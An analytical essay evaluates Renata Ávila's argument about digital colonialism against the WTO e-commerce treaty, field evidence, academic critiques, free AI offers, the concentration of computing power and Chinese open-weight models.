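Several poorer countries have chosen to join the WTO treaty, including Benin, Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Laos and the Philippines. Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, quote some of these countries' officials in DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The Philippine official expects the treaty to help small firms take part in world trade, and The Gambia's trade minister expects it to support innovation and create opportunities for businesses. Small exporters may well gain if buyers can sign contracts electronically and customs offices abroad no longer require paper.

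The treaty also lets a developing country delay applying any provision for up to five years and then extend that delay by two years. Other parties cannot bring a dispute against one of the least developed countries for the first seven years.

WTO and OECD economists estimate that failing to implement the agreement costs about $159 billion in trade a year. They also project that the agreement would add $8.7 trillion to world output by 2040, with the largest benefits in poorer economies. The three lead countries cite both figures in the same DFAT press release. The $8.7 trillion projection depends on every WTO member taking part, which looks unlikely while the United States and India stay out.

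Ávila claims that no conclusive data link e-commerce to development. The economists Victor Couture, Benjamin Faber, Yizhen Gu and Lizhi Liu provided some of the best evidence on the question in *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2021), a randomised study of a programme that Alibaba ran with the Chinese government. The programme gave a village a computer terminal, a manager who helped people buy and sell online, and subsidised parcel delivery.

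The study covered 100 villages in eight counties across three provinces. The economists randomly chose 60 to receive the programme and 40 to go without, surveyed about 2,800 households beforehand and returned a year later.

The programme barely raised the earnings of rural producers and workers. About one in seven households in participating villages used the terminal, and these households benefited from cheaper goods and a wider choice. They tended to be younger and richer and to live in more remote places. Most of the benefit came from better delivery, so villages that already had commercial parcel services gained little.

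These results weaken Jack Ma's claim that e-commerce helps small businesses prosper. They support Ávila on incomes, though a year may be too short for villagers to build up an online business. Cheaper goods in remote villages are also a form of development, so she cannot fairly say that the link is missing altogether. The economists tested terminals and delivery vans, so their study is not evidence for or against signing a treaty on data.

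### Her international remedies

Ávila proposes that governments delay the treaty, pool the free software their public sectors use, widen the agenda beyond trade, and build a movement of digital non-alignment. Countries in this movement would cooperate on technology so that they depend on neither the United States nor China.

The delay happened, but largely for other reasons. The US government wanted freedom to regulate, and India and Pakistan have defended the rule that all members must consent. Delay at the WTO also did not protect Guatemala from a stricter agreement with the United States.

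Pooling software would let several governments share the cost of engineers, which is the main obstacle for a poor country acting alone. Estonia and Finland already do this with X-Road, a free system that lets government databases exchange information, and in 2017 they set up a joint institute to maintain it. A university institute in Bangalore, India, has developed MOSIP, free software for national identity systems, which the Philippines and Morocco have adopted. The Gates Foundation helped pay for MOSIP, so even shared public software may start with money from an American technology fortune. Both projects are older than Ávila's essay, so they show that her proposal is feasible but not that governments acted on it.

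Ávila wants a wider agenda because trade officials tend to treat privacy or education policy as a possible barrier to commerce. UN members moved in this direction in September 2024 with the Global Digital Compact, which covers human rights, data governance and freely shared software. The compact is not legally binding, so a government that neglects it risks much less than one that breaks a trade agreement.

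Ávila takes the idea of digital non-alignment from the Argentine researcher Juan Ortiz Freuler, who proposed it in a June 2020 essay. Its model is the Cold War's Non-Aligned Movement, in which countries such as India, Egypt and Yugoslavia tried to stay independent of both superpowers. In 4S's *Re-networking digital infrastructure* (2025), Ortiz Freuler describes one strand of a new movement in which governments would work together to recover control over technology.

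No such bloc of governments exists yet. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, whose title recalls the 1955 conference of newly independent states in Indonesia, cites Brazil as an example of progress. Brazil has enforced its laws against Elon Musk's X and is pushing for more data to be stored in Brazilian data centres. But Brazil is a large country acting alone, and smaller countries could not easily copy its measures without partners.

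By contrast, the preamble to Guatemala's agreement with the United States, in WTI's *Guatemala* (2026), includes a commitment to "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters".

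## How the essay was used and criticised in debates on AI

The clearest academic use of Ávila's essay is in a paper about AI, although the body of the essay never mentions AI by name. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, Muldoon and Wu (2023) argue that the AI industry depends on inequalities left by colonial rule. They take the "colonial matrix of power" from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who held that colonialism set up lasting control over the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Scholars in this tradition call patterns of power that outlast colonial governments "coloniality".

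Muldoon and Wu quote Ávila's definition of digital colonialism as "the deployment of imperial power over a vast number of people", though in 2018 she had written "quasi-imperial". They also credit her with the point that technology companies, more than states, now hold the dominant position and strengthen it through trade agreements. They cite her in a review of earlier work, where her definition explains the term to readers, and base the rest of their argument on Quijano's theory. They write that Ávila "shows" that American companies seek control of infrastructure to get at poorer countries' data, but she mostly asserts this.

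Muldoon had also co-edited the collection in which her essay appeared, so the citation is weak evidence that the essay had travelled far.

### What Muldoon and Wu add

Ávila writes about people in poor countries mainly as users, pupils and citizens, while Muldoon and Wu also consider them as workers. Their main example is Sama, a San Francisco company whose Kenyan employees labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less harmful. The workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. They read this material in nine-hour shifts, and some reported lasting mental harm.

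Ávila's remedies would do little for subcontracted workers in Kenya. Neither a registry of donated technology nor a rule on government purchasing would cover their pay. Kenya would need stronger labour law, and a company that disliked it could move the work to another country.

Muldoon and Wu also trace AI hardware to mines. Africa supplies about 60 percent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and they describe polluted water and damaged ecosystems in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But the same supply chain includes toxic mining waste in China and electronics factories in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, so it does not divide neatly into colonisers and colonised. Muldoon and Wu accept part of this, noting that European powers exploited China and that China has since pursued its own expansionism.

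Their last addition is the argument that AI developers treat Western ways of classifying knowledge about the world as universal. About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train and test image-recognition systems, came from the United States, and about 1 percent came from China. Figures like these make Ávila's vague phrase about "languages, cultures and belief systems" easier to test. The data are lopsided, but colonial history is only one possible reason. Americans also got online early and posted a great many photographs.

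### Dependent countries or exploited users

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias have a different theory, which they call data colonialism. They argue that companies that turn human life into data for profit are seizing a resource, much as colonial powers seized land. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they say this can happen anywhere, though its effects are worse where it overlaps with the legacy of older colonialism. They see China and the West as its two main centres.

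Suppose Guatemala replaced Google with a national search engine that tracked its users just as closely and sold the data to advertisers. This would resolve much of Ávila's complaint, because Guatemalans could then set the rules through their own government. Couldry and Mejias would see little improvement, because a company would still be profiting from people's data. Their theory also covers a German who uses Google, whom Ávila's account leaves out because it is about poorer countries.

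The two accounts therefore lead to different remedies. Ávila asks governments to buy, regulate and negotiate differently. Couldry and Mejias want a much broader change in how societies think about data, and they doubt that reforming particular companies would be enough.

The historian Quinn Slobodian, writing in The Ideas Letter, makes two criticisms of the idea of data colonialism that are less damaging to Ávila's argument. The first is that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most people never see companies collecting their data. But a government that cannot leave its software supplier usually knows that it is stuck. The second is that many users profit from the system that supposedly colonises them, because more than half of Americans own shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, but this point concerns the rich countries.

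Slobodian also points out that empires governed through local middlemen who gained from the arrangement. Ávila's account would be more convincing if it explained what their modern counterparts stood to gain. African mobile operators, for example, carried Free Basics because they hoped to win paying customers, and South African officials helped to plan Operation Phakisa.

### The Arbor review

Scholars who cite Ávila are often referring to her 2018 article in *Sur*. Couldry and Mejias mention that article in one sentence and do not cite the 2020 essay, while Muldoon and Wu cite both.

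The article, but again not the essay, also appears in *Colonialismo digital*, a review that the Spanish journal *Arbor* published in July 2026. For the review, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) searched ten databases in spring 2025 for "digital colonialism" in English or Spanish. They found 1,175 records, or 631 without duplicates, read 132 texts in full and kept 51. Two readers independently judged which texts to include and agreed well.

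The reviewers left out reports and other work that had not gone through academic publishing, which rules out a think-tank paper like Ávila's essay. They grouped the remaining work by three uses of the term and recommended a name for each use.

| Use | Who dominates | Who is dominated | Name the reviewers recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical: taking data resembles taking land or labour | Technology companies | Users | Data extractivism |
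| Sequential: a new stage of colonialism with new rulers and territories | Technology companies | States and institutions | Digital coloniality |
| Continuist: old colonial domination continues through digital technology | Dominant powers | Formerly colonised countries | Digital colonialism |

García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo cite Ávila's 2018 article when they discuss the continuist use, which they prefer. They do not classify the essay itself, but it seems to fall between the sequential and continuist uses. Ávila's concern for the Global South and her attack on trade law are continuist. But the rulers she describes are "technology empires", which include Chinese companies, and China never colonised Latin America or Africa, so that part of her account fits the sequential use better.

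The categories are not clear-cut. The reviewers list a 2019 article by Couldry and Mejias as metaphorical, yet in 2021 they insisted that they meant colonialism literally. Couldry and Mejias also criticised an earlier group of researchers for using "data colonialism" as a mere metaphor.

### Is "colonialism" the right word?

The sociologist Antonio Casilli objected to loose talk of digital colonialism in 2017, before either of Ávila's two main texts appeared. Couldry and Mejias report that he thought writers were treating any unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial. He also warned against describing former colonies as places without "change and agency".

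In *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, Calzati (2021) makes a related criticism of Couldry and Mejias, arguing that they treat colonialism as a fixed essence and neglect its material history, which causes particular problems when they discuss China. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo write that Casilli and Calzati both think such parallels trivialise colonialism and blur the differences between colonies' histories, including the violence. Other critics object more bluntly that colonial powers killed and enslaved people, which Facebook does not do by collecting clicks.

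Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied and that conquerors also used laws and scientific surveys to take what they wanted. They see the core of colonialism as a claim by a few people to the world's resources. This defence is weak because much of ordinary capitalism would count as colonial under such a broad definition.

García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo have a better reply. They say that physical violence persists in the digital economy, pointing to conflicts over mines, data centres and electronic waste. If companies still obtain minerals through forced labour in a country where a colonial government once did the same, the connection is historical and researchers can investigate it. The same review mentions that undersea cables in Africa follow old slave-trading routes. That is much weaker evidence, since there are good reasons to route both ships and cables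 along a coast.

The better reply helps Muldoon and Wu more than Ávila, whose argument relies little on mines or labour. She could answer Casilli only by showing, country by country, how colonial rule led to today's dependence. She does some of this when she describes who owns the cables and who writes trade law, but not enough to justify the word "colonialism". Her practical argument doesn't need the word, because a ministry that cannot leave its supplier has the same problem whether or not anyone calls it colonised.

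The word "colonialism" may still help rally people. In *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* (2022), Nathan Schneider writes that naming the colonial is "a call to conflict". Schneider also thinks that people who use such language should learn from real anticolonial movements, which practised self-government daily. The decentralisers had argued something similar at the Mozilla Festival.

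### Activists and academics

Casilli's warning about agency applies to Ávila's remark that African digital-rights groups were "easily neutralised". Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, gives a very different picture of activists in the Global South, finding that they developed and popularised the idea of digital colonialism over the previous decade. Nothias argues that this helps explain why scholars in several disciplines arrived at similar theories at about the same time. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, Nothias goes further, saying that activists in many ways inspired the recent scholarship.

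Ávila's career fits this account, since she was writing about digital colonialism before Kwet's article and Couldry and Mejias's book appeared in 2019. But scholars as well as activists used the idea early on. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo found scholars discussing digital technology in colonial terms in 2000 and 2002, one of them in a study of women's internet use in Senegal. So Guadamuz, who traced the term mostly to NetMundial, probably dated its origin too late.

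Reviews that leave out reports and campaign material tend to miss the activists' part in this history, because most activists publish outside academic journals. Ávila's 2018 article was counted because it appeared in *Sur*, an academic journal.

### Ávila on AI

Ávila was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes information that anyone may use and share, as of its May 2026 newsletter (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026). In April 2026 the organisation launched its AI Learning Labs, in which it works with charities and other social organisations to find out how AI might help them. *Introducing OKFN's AI Learning Labs* (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2026) describes the plan as learning to use AI responsibly and sharing the lessons in several languages.

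She discussed the labs with Little and Tsika in *How can open principles become open practice?* She said organisations know that AI could help them, but not whether they can rely on it or how to tell others they are using it. She was "always suspicious of anyone who claims authority on the topic", because even experts are still learning. The Open Knowledge Foundation planned four pilots in different parts of the world. One is with AVANCSO, a Guatemalan research institute that wants to digitise its paper archive. The foundation hopes to make the archive searchable with AI.

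This is more cautious and practical than the 2020 essay. She still argues that people can "reclaim power" over technology and build their own values into it. Her foundation has applied this in a small way by moving its discussion forum onto its own servers, according to its April 2026 newsletter.

The labs are in some tension with her earlier argument about schools. If a charity learns to use AI through one company's chatbot, it may come to rely on that company, just as she feared pupils would. The labs would avoid this only if they taught methods that work with several models, including ones an organisation can run itself.

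### Free AI for students and governments

In an interview with NYU, Nothias compares the "free" AI tools that companies now promote with Free Basics, and warns against confusing tools that cost nothing with tools that leave people free.

Companies have offered free AI subscriptions in India, which banned Free Basics in 2016. In July 2025 the mobile operator Airtel, Facebook's main partner for Free Basics in Africa, offered its 360 million Indian customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search tool. That autumn Google offered eligible Jio customers eighteen months of its paid AI plan, and OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of a cheaper ChatGPT subscription. Google also offered students in Indonesia and Brazil a free year. India's ban does not clearly apply to such offers, because it concerned the price of data rather than subscriptions.

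The offers seem to closely resemble the free services in Ávila's argument, but it is less certain that people will come to depend on them. Three rivals were giving Indians similar products within a few months, and a student who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another in a minute, while leaving WhatsApp is harder. The number of people who start paying when their free period ends would be better evidence of dependence than the number who accept the offer.

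A government could become stuck more easily, for instance by building its benefits system around one company's model and training its staff to use it. But companies also court rich governments this way. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their AI to American federal agencies for a dollar. Companies everywhere use near-free AI to win customers, and it is a problem of colonialism only where the receiving government has much less power to refuse it or to stop using it.

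### Who owns the computers

The concentration of computing power fits Ávila's argument best. She included the ownership of computing power in her definition of digital colonialism before chatbots were popular, and AI has made it matter far more. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) report that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and cite a forecast that training a leading AI model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, so their governments have more basic things to pay for.

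A government that rents computers abroad may have little say over the price or over which country's law applies. Publicly built systems can have the same problem. Cámara and Schoemaker note that governments build digital identity and payment systems with open-source software partly to escape foreign suppliers, but these systems still need a lot of cloud capacity.

But the same concentration makes many rich countries dependent too. The *Arbor* review cites research that describes Spain, once the ruler of Guatemala, as an emerging "digital colony". If Spain and Guatemala depend on the same American companies, their colonial past cannot fully explain their dependence. Guatemala's smaller budget and weaker bargaining position would explain more of the difference between them.

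Some countries in the Global South are less dependent than others. Okolo and Raji name Bangalore, São Paulo and Lagos among the cities that are becoming centres of AI work, and they count 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. The interview published by the Institute of Network Cultures describes Brazil as a regional power that spies on its neighbours. Ávila's argument fits particular countries better than the Global South as a whole.

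Ávila's concern has since become part of mainstream politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI sovereignty as a formerly niche idea that is now a cornerstone of digital policy. However, Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) points out that no country can be fully independent, because AI relies on research, supply chains and data from all over the world. Digital non-alignment is a more realistic aim, since it requires only that a country have more than one option.

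### Chinese models that anyone can download

Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have given countries another option by publishing open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. Open-weight models offer less than free software does, because the companies usually withhold the training data, so outsiders cannot fully check how the models were made.

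These models are the hardest case for Ávila's argument because they reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and Alibaba, the company behind her main Chinese example, now gives them away. Microsoft could cut off Nayara's email in India because the service ran on Microsoft's computers, but no company can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded onto its own machines.

But the ministry still needs those machines and engineers to run them. Ashoka's *Building Ethical AI* expects open-weight models to remain out of reach for most organisations. Carolina Rossini, whose opinion piece UMass Amherst (2026) summarises, thinks such models give countries more autonomy than closed ones. But Rossini warns that a country may just exchange one foreign provider for another unless there are standards for real openness and wider access to computing power. The ministry may also have to wait for the Chinese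 company to publish each improved version, and the company could stop doing so.

The models also carry political values. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or gave the official Chinese answers. This is a much clearer case of foreign "belief systems" built into technology than any that Ávila gave. But in February 2025 Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. A government with enough skilled people could do the same, but it could not retrain a closed model that it can only rent.

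A country that runs a Chinese model on rented American servers depends on both powers to some extent. It is still better off than one that rents everything from a single company, because it can replace either the model or the servers and keep the other.
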